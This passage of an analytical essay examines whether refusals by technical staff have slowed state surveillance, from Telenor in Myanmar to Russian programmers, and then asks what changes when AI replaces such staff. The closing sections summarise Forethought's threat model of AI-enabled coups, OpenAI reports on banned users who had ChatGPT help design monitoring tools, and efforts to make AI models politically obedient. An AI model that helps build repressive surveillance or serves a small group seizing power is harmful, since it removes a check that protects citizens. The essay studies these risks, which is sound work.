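Hospitals and schools need many skilled people every day, whereas the army could keep arresting people without doctors or train drivers. Some of the officials who stayed at their posts had jobs much closer to the repression. Frontier Myanmar interviewed a woman who kept working at the Ministry of Home Affairs, which controls the police, even though she despised the regime and felt ashamed whenever she read criticism of people who had not joined the strike.

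### The order to install interception equipment

The army prepared its surveillance before the coup. In late 2020, officials pressed phone and internet companies to install interception equipment and told them they could not refuse, according to Inquirer's *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021), a Reuters investigation. Such equipment copies a chosen customer's calls, messages or web traffic from inside the operator's network and sends them to the authorities.

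In many countries, a phone company's staff switch on each tap after receiving a legal order, so they can object to a particular one. The system planned in Myanmar would let officials listen to calls and locate phones without the companies' help. Engineers at a phone company could therefore refuse to activate the system, but once it was running they would have no chance to object to individual taps.

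The Norwegian company Telenor had 18 million customers in Myanmar, a country of 54 million people. It bought an interception gateway from the German manufacturer Utimaco in November 2017, according to the campaign group Justice For Myanmar (2025). The European Union imposed sanctions on such equipment in April 2018, and Norway followed in July. The Norwegian National Contact Point, an official body that examines complaints against companies under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, found in its *Final Statement* (2025) that Telenor had nevertheless installed the gateway, tested it and made it "ready for use".

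Telenor says it never activated the equipment, although the military pressed it hard to do so after the coup. In September 2021 it said that activation would break sanctions and that Myanmar had no laws to protect customers from abuse. The sanctions probably helped Telenor hold out, because they also barred the software updates the system needed. The company has since said that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the military had threatened its employees.

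On the night of the coup, soldiers broke into data centres and cut internet cables. When employees at one centre resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors. Executives from Telenor and the Qatari operator Ooredoo who protested against the army's orders heard that their companies could lose their licences. Soldiers can disrupt a protest by cutting cables without an engineer's help, but the police cannot identify its organisers that way.

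Telenor did give the police such information. After the coup, it complied with every military request for customers' past records, which show whom they called and where they were, but not what they said. It received 153 such requests in 2021, up from 97 the year before, and each could cover several people. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reported that 1,300 customers were affected.

One of them was Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament. The military asked for his call logs on 31 October 2021. Telenor's staff in Myanmar judged that handing them over would probably lead to his arrest, but the company did so anyway, according to *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that supports the lawsuit. Soldiers arrested Zeya Thaw on 18 November, and the junta executed him the following July. The Contact Point could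 not establish whether the records led to any particular arrest, but thought they were probably "part of a puzzle".

Telenor's refusal to activate the gateway may have spared millions of people from live interception on its network for about a year. It did much less for anyone whose number the military already had, because call logs could reveal that person's contacts and movements. Switching to one of the two operators that the junta controlled did not protect people from either form of surveillance. By May 2021, two industry sources had told Reuters that military and intelligence agencies were already tracing SIM cards and intercepting some calls.

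### What Telenor sold

To leave Myanmar, Telenor considered giving its licence back to the government, shutting down the network at once or selling the business. Telenor (2024) maintains that the order to activate interception forced it to leave and that a sale was the least harmful choice, because hospitals, banks and 18 million customers would keep their connections. In July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, and said this would keep one operator independent of the regime.

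The junta then insisted on a local majority owner. Telenor completed the sale in March 2022, and the interception gateway and stored customer records went with the business. As far as the Contact Point knew, the contract with M1 did not require the buyer to adopt any human rights safeguards. By September 2022 Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate linked to the military, held 80 per cent of the holding company that owned the business, now called ATOM, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar's mobile carriers weigh options as military tightens grip* (2022).

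Telenor had considered deleting the records, but its data centre was in an area under martial law, and it believed that employees who wiped them could face execution without trial. Deletion would also have taken long enough for the military to notice. The Norwegian National Contact Point accepted that the danger was serious, but criticised Telenor for always putting its employees first without weighing the risk to them against the risk to customers in each case. It also faulted the company for having no exit plan before the coup. Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of these conclusions.

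By 2024 an independent study, which Telenor had funded as part of mediation with its critics, assumed that live interception was likely active at all four mobile operators. If so, Telenor's departure ended the protection its refusal had given. Polaroid's departure from South Africa, which its workers had wanted, at least cut off a supplier of film, whereas Telenor left its equipment and records to an owner with much less reason to resist.

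Telenor might not have protected its customers for much longer by staying in Myanmar, since the military could have threatened the company's employees or seized the network. Telenor could have limited the harm more safely before February 2021 by keeping less data or declining to install the gateway. It might have lost its licence for declining, but its engineers would not have risked execution.

In September 2026 Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters and charged the company on suspicion of complicity in crimes against humanity and of breaking sanctions. They have charged no individuals. Telenor replied that its employees had risked "imprisonment, torture or the death penalty" and that it had no real choice (The Straits Times, *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, 2026). A police lawyer called Telenor's position "extremely demanding"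 but said the threshold for justifying the handover was very high (Norway's News in English, *Authorities raid Telenor offices*, 2026). The same week a Norwegian court allowed a class action to go ahead on behalf of at least 1,253 customers (Digi.no, *Myanmar-saken*).

### The programmers who left Russia

Russia's technology workers left in two waves in 2022, after the invasion in February and after President Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation in September. In December the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, or 10 per cent of the total, had left and not come back (Interfax, *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022*, 2022). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) quoted him as saying that many others had returned.

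The minister also said that 80 per cent of those abroad still worked for Russian companies. By his figures, Russian employers had lost only about 20,000 people, or 2 per cent of the workforce. He had an obvious interest in keeping the number low, but he did have some data. Interfax's *IT sector's backbone staff remains in Russia* (2022) reports that in May phone companies had given his ministry an analysis of the SIM cards of people who had left and come back.

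Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) gave a higher estimate, reporting that one in four developers may have left. One researcher it cites, Johannes Wachs, tracked the locations programmers gave on their GitHub profiles. By November 2022, about 11 per cent of the Russian developers he followed had listed a new country, and another 13 per cent had removed or obscured their location. Together the two groups make up about a quarter, but some in the second may have stayed in Russia and hidden their location out of caution. Wachs also found that those who left had been more active than those who stayed, so the loss of skill may have been larger than the count suggests.

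The government valued these workers. Within weeks of the invasion, it exempted accredited technology companies from profit tax until the end of 2024 and let their young employees postpone military service. When it called up reservists in September, it exempted many graduates who worked in IT and telecommunications. Shadayev opposed a ban on remote work from abroad, arguing that it would only push people into foreign companies. East-West Digital News' *100,000 IT professionals left Russia this year, minister acknowledges* reports that he would consider restrictions only for work on government IT systems, and that his ministry proposed a programme to attract emigrants back. Unlike East Germany, which had closed its border to keep its engineers, Russia could let its programmers leave and still have many of them work for it remotely.

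Some people left because they feared the draft or because their employers had moved, not because they refused to take part in repression or war. A Russian bank still had the skills of a programmer who avoided the draft and kept working for it from Armenia, even though the army could not use him as a soldier.

### Russia's internet controls since 2022

Russia had built much of its filtering system before the programmers left. A 2019 law required internet providers to install equipment that inspects traffic and can slow or block particular services. The state regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls this equipment remotely and used it to slow Twitter in March 2021. The security service already had direct access to operators' networks through SORM, an interception system that dates from the 1990s.

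Russia expanded its internet controls after the invasion. It blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in March 2022 and slowed YouTube severely in 2024. In 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and local authorities repeatedly shut off mobile internet. Early in 2026 the government moved to block WhatsApp altogether. Officials say that foreign platforms break Russian law and help fraudsters and terrorists, and that the mobile shutdowns protect against Ukrainian drones.

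The controls might have spread even faster if everyone had stayed, so this growth does not prove that emigration had no effect. But no delay was clearly caused by missing staff. The government waited two years before slowing down YouTube, but this could easily be because it was reluctant to anger millions of viewers before Russian video sites were ready to replace YouTube.

### Why the surveillance systems kept running

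The strikers in Myanmar stopped work at about the same time, in services that needed many of them every day. Russia's emigrants left separately, from banks, games studios and online shops as well as from companies that worked for the state. A filtering centre that lost ten of its hundred engineers might struggle for a few months, but it could hire from the much larger number who stayed in the country. The centre would stop only if most of its engineers left together, and nothing suggests that this happened in Russia.

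A mass strike can involve more workers than a government can replace, but it also hurts patients, pupils and people waiting for wages. It may still fail to disrupt surveillance if the system needs few local staff, or if the government can buy from abroad both the equipment and the skill to run it.

In September 2025 Justice For Myanmar published an investigation of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that had supplied Myanmar's junta with a commercial version of China's "Great Firewall". Documents in the investigation describe equipment in 26 data centres, which the junta's National Cyber Security Center manages centrally. The system can track individual users' traffic and locate their phones through nearby cell towers. The report names 13 telecommunications companies that took part, including ATOM, Telenor's former business.

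Along with its machines, Geedge provided training, on-site engineers and long-term support, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the investigation. The junta could therefore censor the internet without persuading many striking engineers to return. It bought other systems in the same way, and Human Rights Myanmar lists cameras and facial recognition from the Chinese companies Dahua, Huawei and Hikvision.

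The strike may have contributed to the junta's need for foreign engineers, but the army would probably have imported much of this technology anyway, because it had planned to buy interception equipment before the coup and Myanmar had little experience of building such systems. Local companies still had to house the equipment in their data centres and connect it to their networks, which gave their technical staff some opportunity to obstruct it. Doing so would have been risky, since the junta had already held data-centre staff at gunpoint.

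Importing the system made the junta dependent on its supplier instead. European sanctions had kept Telenor from getting the software updates its German gateway needed. A similar ban by China could eventually weaken the firewall, since filters need frequent changes to block new ways around them. But Geedge has links to the Chinese government, so its engineers would have to refuse work that their own state may well support.

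## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Between 1940 and 2026, technical staff who withheld their help sometimes ended a project or drove out a supplier, but the repression nearly always continued by other means. The table's confidence column shows how well the evidence supports the listed effect and the staff's part in it.

| Case | Form of non-cooperation | What staff withheld | Substitute route | Effect | Confidence |
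|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1941–44 (Carmille) | Slow-walking | A national punch-card file of Jews | Police and prefects' card files, street round-ups | No national file; lives saved unknown | Medium |
| Dutch, Norwegian and US registration and census chiefs, 1940–43 | None, apart from Lentz's late attempt to resign | Nothing important | None needed | None | Fairly high |
| Dutch registry staff, 1943–44 | Secret falsification | Accurate records | Searches, informers | Safer forged papers; no halt to deportations | Medium |
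| Norway, 1940 (Konstad) | Hidden refusal | A register of refugees | New forms in 1942 | Delay of nearly two years | Medium |
| Soviet prison laboratories | Possible slow-walking; one open refusal | Unknown effort; Trakhtman's leadership | Other prisoners, free engineers | No speech institute; voice research continued | Low |
| East Germany, to 1961 | Exit | Skilled labour of all kinds | A closed border, doctors from allied states | Economic damage; none known to the Stasi | High for the economy, low for the Stasi |
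| Polaroid, 1970–77 | Open protest, then a leak | No technical work | Other film and cameras | Polaroid left; passbooks continued | High |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Open protest, some exit | A few people's work | Other contractors | Google left; Maven continued | High |
| Google, Dragonfly, 2017–19 | Leak; reviewers' objections | Search data | Baidu, existing censorship | The project ended | Medium |
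| Google, Pentagon contract, 2026 | Open protest, exit | A few people's work | Other AI suppliers | No known change in terms | High |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2024–25 | Open protest, leak | No work the unit is known to have needed | Another cloud, own servers | Loss of some services; surveillance probably costlier for a time | High for the cut-off, low for the surveillance |
| ICE and Nimbus contracts, 2018–26 | Open protest, some exit | Little | Mostly none needed | Chef left; larger contracts continued | Medium |
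| Myanmar strike, 2021 | Mass open refusal | Work in hospitals, schools, banks and railways | Soldiers, Chinese equipment and engineers | Services stopped; surveillance grew | High |
| Telenor, 2021–22 | Open refusal by the company | Live interception | Call logs, other operators, a new owner | About a year without live interception on its network | Medium |
| Russia, 2022 | Exit | Part of the programming workforce | Remaining staff, remote work | No visible delay to internet controls | Low |

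Three of these projects were never completed: Carmille's national file, the speech institute and Dragonfly. The institute and Dragonfly might have failed even without resistance from staff.

### How many people have to refuse

Suppose a project needs *k* workers with a particular skill, and *N* people have it. If a share *r* of them refuse, *N*(1 − *r*) are still willing. The project stops only if that number is smaller than *k*.

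The number of spare specialists matters most, because if *N* people can do the work and a project needs *k* of them, stopping it takes *N* − *k* + 1 refusals. If a surveillance system needs 50 ordinary programmers in a country with 10,000 of them, stopping it would take 9,951 refusals. Even if 99 per cent refuse, 100 are still willing, twice as many as the project needs. But if a system needs 50 of the only 60 people who understand a certain kind of machine, 11 refusals are enough. If 20 per cent refuse, 48 remain and the project stops.

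The project with 48 people stops only until the government finds two more. If training a specialist takes eighteen months, the twelve refusers have delayed the project by eighteen months, or longer if they were also the only people who could teach the skill. Some work can continue more slowly with too few people. If 50 people would have finished in twelve months, 48 can do the same work in twelve and a half. A strict minimum applies only when specialists do separate tasks that nobody else can take over. An understaffed office can also stay open and do its work badly, as South Africa's fingerprint bureau did.

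Refusals can delay a government even when there are many specialists. If a ministry approached the 10,000 programmers at random, it would have to ask about 5,000 of them to find 50 who agreed, and one of those who refused might tell a newspaper. But willing people often volunteer, as Henri Bunle did twice in 1941. The government can also make more people willing by offering them money or threatening them.

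A system usually takes fewer workers to run than to build. Suppose 60 specialists are available, and a register takes 50 of them to build but only five to run. Eleven refusals would be enough to prevent its construction, but stopping it once it was built would take 56. Anything else that reduces the number of workers needed, including AI that does part of the work, also raises the number of refusals required.

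### Five conditions that might make refusal effective

Scarce skills give technical staff leverage, but only if they use it by refusing. Palantir's engineers were hard to replace, but no large group of them is known to have refused to build ImmigrationOS. At Marfino, scarcity mostly gave the police a reason to lock specialists up. Myanmar's strikers had fairly common skills, but they stopped trains and emptied hospitals because so many of them walked out at once.

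The effect of a refusal probably depends most on whether the government can get the work done another way. This explains why Google staff could end Dragonfly but not Chinese censorship, and why Google could leave Maven without stopping it. None of the cases fully tests this, because every government that needed a substitute had one. But some substitutes were worse than others, which is why Carmille's delay could have mattered more in southern France than in Paris.

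Acting early also has a good record. Konstad gave up his register on the first day of the invasion, whereas Lentz tried to resign only after he had finished his identity card and index. But the advantage of acting early may look larger than it is, because new projects often fail for other reasons. Acting late can also help. The Dutch registry staff who falsified records helped people with forged papers years after the registers were complete.

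Collective action and secret action suit different places. In occupied Europe, the more effective resisters worked in secret, because a petition would have given the police a list of names. American employees could organise openly because they risked their jobs, not their lives. But the number of people involved explains little by itself, since the Myanmar strike was by far the largest refusal and surveillance still grew. People who refused openly and alone had the weakest record. Trætteberg's colleague handed over the tax returns he had withheld, and Liguori's resignation did not change Google's contract.

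Outside allies mattered most when the employer was a company with a reputation to protect. Polaroid, Google in 2018, Chef and Microsoft all pulled back after publicity. The protests over Nimbus and the 2026 Pentagon contract also received plenty of press coverage, but both contracts went ahead. In the Polaroid and Microsoft cases, by contrast, a leak showed that a customer or distributor had broken the company's public rule. Carmille and Konstad had no free press or independent court to turn to. European sanctions helped Telenor for a while by giving it a legal reason to refuse the junta.

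Substitutes and timing therefore seem to explain more of the outcomes than the other conditions. This ranking is only a judgement, because there are few cases and several conditions often occur together.

### What refusing cost German soldiers and policemen

People who took part in repression have often said they would have died if they refused. The historian David Kitterman tested this excuse by collecting 85 documented cases in which German soldiers, SS men or policemen refused to shoot Jews or Soviet prisoners of war. *Ordinary Soldiers* (Prescott, Beorn and colleagues, 2016), a case study for training American officers, reports that 49 of the refusers suffered no consequences. Superiors reprimanded 15, transferred 14, investigated five and sent three to combat units, and one man went to prison. Some men appear in more than one of these groups. Kitterman later extended his collection to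 135 individuals or groups and still found nobody who had died for refusing, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*.

The collection might understate the danger of refusing, because a man shot for it could not have described it after the war. But defendants at the post-war trials had a strong motive to find such a man, and Daniel Goldhagen found that defence lawyers could not name anyone executed or sent to a concentration camp for disobeying an order to kill Jews (JTA, *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS*).

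Lieutenant Hornig received one of the harshest punishments after he refused to take part in the execution of 780 Soviet prisoners of war in November 1941 and told his troops that the order was illegal. SS and police courts tried him for disobedience and for undermining the troops' fighting spirit, but convicted him only on the second charge. He spent the rest of the war in the Buchenwald concentration camp. An officer who persuaded others to refuse was a bigger problem for those in charge than a single man who stepped aside, because they could easily replace one man.

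Nazi leaders also planned for some refusals. In JTA's *Nazi Commanders Could Have Avoided Executions of Jews, German Testifies*, the historian Günther Seraphim cites orders from Hitler and Himmler to transfer SS men who were too "soft" for executions.

The effect of a refusal depended heavily on who refused, as events in one German battalion in Belarus in October 1941 show. Its commander ordered three companies to kill all the Jews in their areas. One company commander obeyed at once. Another, Josef Sibille, refused repeatedly on behalf of his whole company and suffered nothing for it beyond a reputation for softness. He kept his men out of the killing, but another unit could have taken their place, and it is unclear whether he saved anyone.

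The third commander, Friedrich Nöll, hesitated and then asked for volunteers. Nobody stepped forward, so he told his first sergeant to carry out the order, and a platoon shot 114 people. One sergeant got himself excused by saying "there were enough people who would do this voluntarily". Two other men apparently missed on purpose, and a local policeman killed their victim instead. The willing in the model therefore include everyone who will obey a direct order, which may be far more people than would volunteer. The court that later convicted Nöll thought the battalion commander might have reconsidered if two company commanders had protested together.

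Kitterman's findings are better evidence of the risks of refusing than of its effects on technical projects. Shooting unarmed people takes no rare skill, and research discussed in The New York Review of Books has repeatedly confirmed that ordinary German men became mass killers, so there were a great many possible substitutes. A statistician who was hard to replace and faced similarly mild penalties would have had more influence. But the penalties were not mild everywhere, and Telenor had good reason to fear for its employees in Myanmar.

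### When soldiers and police change sides

Researchers have studied defections from armies and police forces in far more cases than refusals by technical staff. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which opposed a government or an occupation or sought secession. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. When a government used violence against a campaign, large-scale defections from its security forces more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success.

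The size of this effect is very uncertain. Nepstad's *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (2016) reports that a book by the same two researchers found civil resistance 46 times more likely to bring regime change if the military defected. Soldiers may also defect because they already expect the government to fall. Defections occurred in only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so they were not always necessary. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth also cautions that a split within a regime may not bring real change.

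Stephan and Chenoweth's measure excluded civil servants, the group closest to technical staff. They suggested that shifts in loyalty among civilians or officials could matter even when the army stayed loyal, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. They expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more military defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference.

Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that such results are mixed partly because researchers have grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. In their data, nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support. Desertion and switching sides were more likely during violent campaigns. Shirking resembles slow-walking, so mass protest might also encourage technical staff to work slowly, although the study did not examine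 them.

Soldiers who defect can bring down a government because they take away the force that protects it, while a programmer's refusal usually affects one system. Soldiers facing a crowd also have to decide at about the same time and can see what the others do. The statisticians and engineers in most of these cases decided months apart, often without knowing whether anyone would join them.

How much desertion weakens an army also depends on whether it can replace the deserters. Nussio and Ugarriza write that in Afghanistan the replacements were poorly suited to fighting in the mountains, which contributed to the Soviet defeat, whereas the Syrian army found suitable ones.

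Governments can also organise their forces to make defection less likely. In a study summarised by Peace Science Digest, moving from minimal to moderate division of the security forces into specialised branches cut the likelihood of defection in an average country from 76 to 14 per cent. The Stasi's practice of splitting up tasks may have worked similarly. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found more defection where rulers had taken a broad set of measures to guard against coups. Both findings could be right if soldiers accept a division of labour but resent being set to watch one another.

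### Plans that governments dropped because they expected refusal

A government might abandon a plan because it expects its staff to refuse. The threat of refusal would then have worked, but historians would have no refusal to study.

Suppose a register is worth 100 to a ministry and costs 60, which the ministry loses if its staff refuse to finish the job. If ministers think there is an even chance of refusal, the expected benefit is 50, less than the cost, so they do better not to start. But if a foreign supplier can remove the risk for an extra 20, the register costs 80 and is still worth 100, so the ministry goes ahead. Expected refusal therefore deters a government mainly when substitutes are expensive or unavailable.

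In these cases, governments that expected resistance usually took steps to limit its effect. Myanmar's officials demanded interception equipment they could operate without the phone companies' help, and Israel wrote terms for Nimbus that made it hard for Google and Amazon to withdraw. The closest any case came to deterrence was after Maven, when some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, but Google still got a contract.

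The evidence is also biased toward plans that went ahead, because equipment orders and contracts leave records, while a plan that a minister dropped after a quiet conversation may leave none. Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem in research on protest, where movements choose tactics based on their expected chances of success, so the results of those tactics can mislead. The cases here probably understate how much refusal has restrained governments, especially where no substitute was available, but we can't use them to estimate by how much. The best evidence would be minutes, feasibility studies and cancelled budgets that show officials worrying about whether their staff would cooperate.

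### The problem with famous cases

These cases are in the record partly because someone thought them worth writing about. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged the same problem in their data, which leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start. They asked experts to name failed campaigns they had missed, but accepted that some would still be absent.

If writers prefer stories in which a refusal worked, the typical refusal achieved even less than the table suggests, because an engineer who resigned in protest and was quickly replaced is unlikely to have been written about. The table also omits undetected slow-walking, which makes resistance look less effective than it was. The recent cases come mostly from American companies, whose employees can talk to reporters more safely than their counterparts elsewhere. The table includes no cases from China's surveillance of its own population.

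Counting the successes in the table therefore would not give a reliable success rate. A fairer sample would start with a complete list of one government's surveillance contracts over several years and look for non-cooperation in each, including projects nobody has written about. Even that would miss plans officials gave up before signing anything.

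## What changes when AI systems replace the staff

Governments that lost some of their technical staff could usually find other people to do the work. AI gives them a substitute they can copy as often as they like and may not have to persuade. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have needed other people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this limit. Their main subject is how a small group could seize a country, but much of their argument depends on this claim about staff.

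### The argument, and the reply that little would be lost

The claim has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Rulers depend on many people, including soldiers, civil servants and the workers who keep the economy going.
2. Some of these people refuse illegal or unethical orders, which limits what rulers can do.
3. AI will become able to do these people's work.
4. Rulers will be able to make AI systems obey one person or a small group.
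5. So if governments and armies deploy such systems widely, a check on rulers disappears.

The first premise describes the past well, although La Boétie's chain of favours suggests that a ruler needs the right people more than he needs a majority. In the AXRP episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed back power. He thinks a similar government with powerful enough AI could replace the people who would not cooperate.

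The second premise fits soldiers better than technical staff. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow such orders "a crucial check on power", and large defections from the security forces have helped bring down governments. Refusals by statisticians and programmers seldom stopped anything, so one could reply that governments would gain little by replacing them.

This reply is mostly right about open refusal by ordinary programmers. It is less convincing about leaks, which did more than refusals to end Polaroid's sales to South Africa and Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's storage. It also overlooks that the refusals failed because other people took over the work, and each of them might also stall, talk to a reporter or refuse. An AI system can take over the work without bringing anyone new into the project.

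### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its argument depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Some of the best evidence of progress since then comes from AI companies' own use of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks without instructions for each step. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

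Part of this increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The results also varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Even so, the median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

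Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an outside evaluator, also found rapid improvement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

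Most repressive systems need much less original work than AI research does. Matching a banned union's membership list against a national address file is a routine programming job that an agent with one competent supervisor can very probably do. The third premise already largely holds for work of this kind. It is less certain for large systems that must run for years without serious errors, because an agent that fails at some tasks still needs someone who can identify the failures.

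### The work that still needs people

AI could have replaced the people who filled in and sorted the cards for the Paris round-up of July 1942, but not the thousands of police who searched the homes. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour each to run and could cost less than $1 once factories mass-produce them. It also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

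Automation is likely to replace technical staff before it replaces most police and soldiers, whose refusals have mattered more. A government could replace all its programmers and still have police who refuse to fire on a crowd. But it might need fewer police, because officers with accurate addresses waste less time going to empty flats.

AI also depends on people who build chips, maintain power supplies and repair servers. They would find it hard to refuse only the repressive part of the work. A technician usually cannot see what any customer is running, and shutting down a shared data centre may also cut off hospitals and banks.

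Supervisors are harder to replace with AI because somebody has to decide what the system is for and whether its results are good enough. In an example from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. That engineer could still say no, but a government needs far fewer people to approve work than to do it, and it can choose them for their loyalty.

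### AI and human censors in China

Censorship in China provides the most direct evidence of what happens to staff when a state automates repression. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute paid for by the Human Rights Foundation, concludes that AI now does much of the censoring. Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own users, and the largest companies sell smaller ones the software to do it.

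In Baidu's product, for example, models estimate how likely each post, picture or video is to break the rules. Depending on that estimate, the system blocks the item, limits its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers handle satire, coded language and other doubtful cases, and their decisions are used to train the models further.

Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies were still hiring reviewers. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a feel for the news, and usually offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840), less than the average wage in large cities. More than 3,000 staffing companies were recruiting and supplying reviewers. The advertisements cannot show whether the total number of censors has risen or fallen, but they suggest that AI has so far done more to increase how much material each reviewer can cover than to replace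 reviewers.

The reviewers also help make themselves replaceable. Many job advertisements ask them to report the software's mistakes and point out new slang, so that engineers can improve the software. When a reviewer resigns after two years of this, the system retains much of her judgement, much as Lentz's register would have kept working without him. These low-paid graduates were probably never hard to replace, so the change matters more for reviewers with rarer skills, such as knowledge of Uyghur or Tibetan. Chinese commercial models handle both languages poorly because companies have little to gain from improving them. The government is now paying for better models, and one stated purpose is to monitor what people say in these languages.

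A leaked dataset suggests that the automation is becoming more precise. Global Voices (2025) describes 133,000 pieces of content, with instructions for an AI model to sort them into 38 categories and rank them by sensitivity. Older filters looked for banned words, while a language model can recognise a complaint that contains none of them. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a model trained this way would make the state's control of information much more efficient. But nobody has established where the dataset came from, and it does not show how many censors such a model replaced, if any.

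The Chinese government presents its controls as protection for the public. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign against AI-generated falsehoods, impersonation and material harmful to children. Officials removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Many other countries police such material too, and the report does not specify how much of the work AI did.

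Automation may also make new kinds of control possible. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically do the work of enforcing such a broad law. They don't estimate how much labour this would take, and a government may pass a law that it intends to enforce only selectively. But if they are right, AI would remove a limit on repression set by a shortage of workers rather than by their refusal. South Africa's fingerprint bureau failed because it could not find enough experts, a shortage that a government today could address by buying software.

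### What banned users asked ChatGPT to do

Several OpenAI reports on users it banned for designing monitoring tools with ChatGPT's help show which parts of the work people were already handing to AI. In *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), users who were probably in China had ChatGPT debug a program meant to search social media for calls to attend human rights protests abroad. They also had it write sales material claiming that the findings went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, which OpenAI could not confirm.

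OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs. Another user asked for help with project plans for a social media "probe". OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another group of banned accounts that also sought help designing monitoring systems.

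A junior programmer or office assistant would otherwise have done most of this work. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had used its models to do the monitoring itself, and in October 2025 it described the pattern as individuals using ChatGPT, not a large institution adopting it. An operation by Chinese law enforcement that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 still needed a great deal of labour. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo called such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", as quoted in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

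These reports cover only users whom OpenAI noticed on its own service. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers would not appear in them, so they probably understate how much of this work AI does.

### Can governments make AI obey?

The fourth premise requires a system that does what its controller wants even when a human employee would object. Forethought does not expect AI to be completely loyal to leaders by default. It expects pressure to make AI follow the law, but worries that leaders could overcome that pressure in a crisis, or that nobody will have specified what the system should do when the law and the leader conflict. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI into every government department with minimal legal checks, and the AI replaces the staff despite protests and resignations.

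China has tried harder than most countries to make AI politically obedient. A national standard requires companies to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent is "illegal or undesirable information". They must also test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. But Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues note in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that training a model to avoid sensitive subjects is not necessarily reliable enough for strict controls. They point to blocking by outside services as another way to censor models' output.

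An unreliable model can still be useful to a government if a second system catches its mistakes. The Chinese rules are also meant to make models obey Communist Party policy, as interpreted by many officials and companies, rather than one individual. This distinction matters a great deal for a coup but much less for replacing staff, because a ministry that wants to replace a reluctant programmer only needs a system that will not object to the ministry's orders. Some models refuse such requests, and some developers forbid them.

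Engineers have to make a model obedient, and they could refuse. But once they have finished, a ministry can run as many copies as its computers can handle. It would have had to recruit, screen and pay each human replacement separately.

### What automation does to each form of non-cooperation

Open refusal becomes less disruptive because the employer can replace the refuser sooner. If AI agents can cover the missing work, a delay that would have lasted until new specialists were trained could shrink to days. Petitions may also become less effective, because a warning about losing talent, like the one in the Maven letter, only works if the company is worried about losing it.

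The people who remain could gain leverage if AI cannot do their work. If an office shrinks from 200 people to ten, it may be very hard to run without three of them. But the government will know who they are, and it can pay ten people better and watch them much more closely than it could 200. A smaller staff is also easier to select carefully, as the Stasi did.

AI probably weakens slow-walking the most, because a manager who suspects deliberate delay no longer has to find a second specialist. He can give the same task to an AI agent and compare the results, or ask it to check an engineer's code for unnecessary steps. Carmille could tell Vallat that a census of Jews raised serious technical problems, but with a capable AI system, Vallat could have asked for a second opinion the same afternoon.

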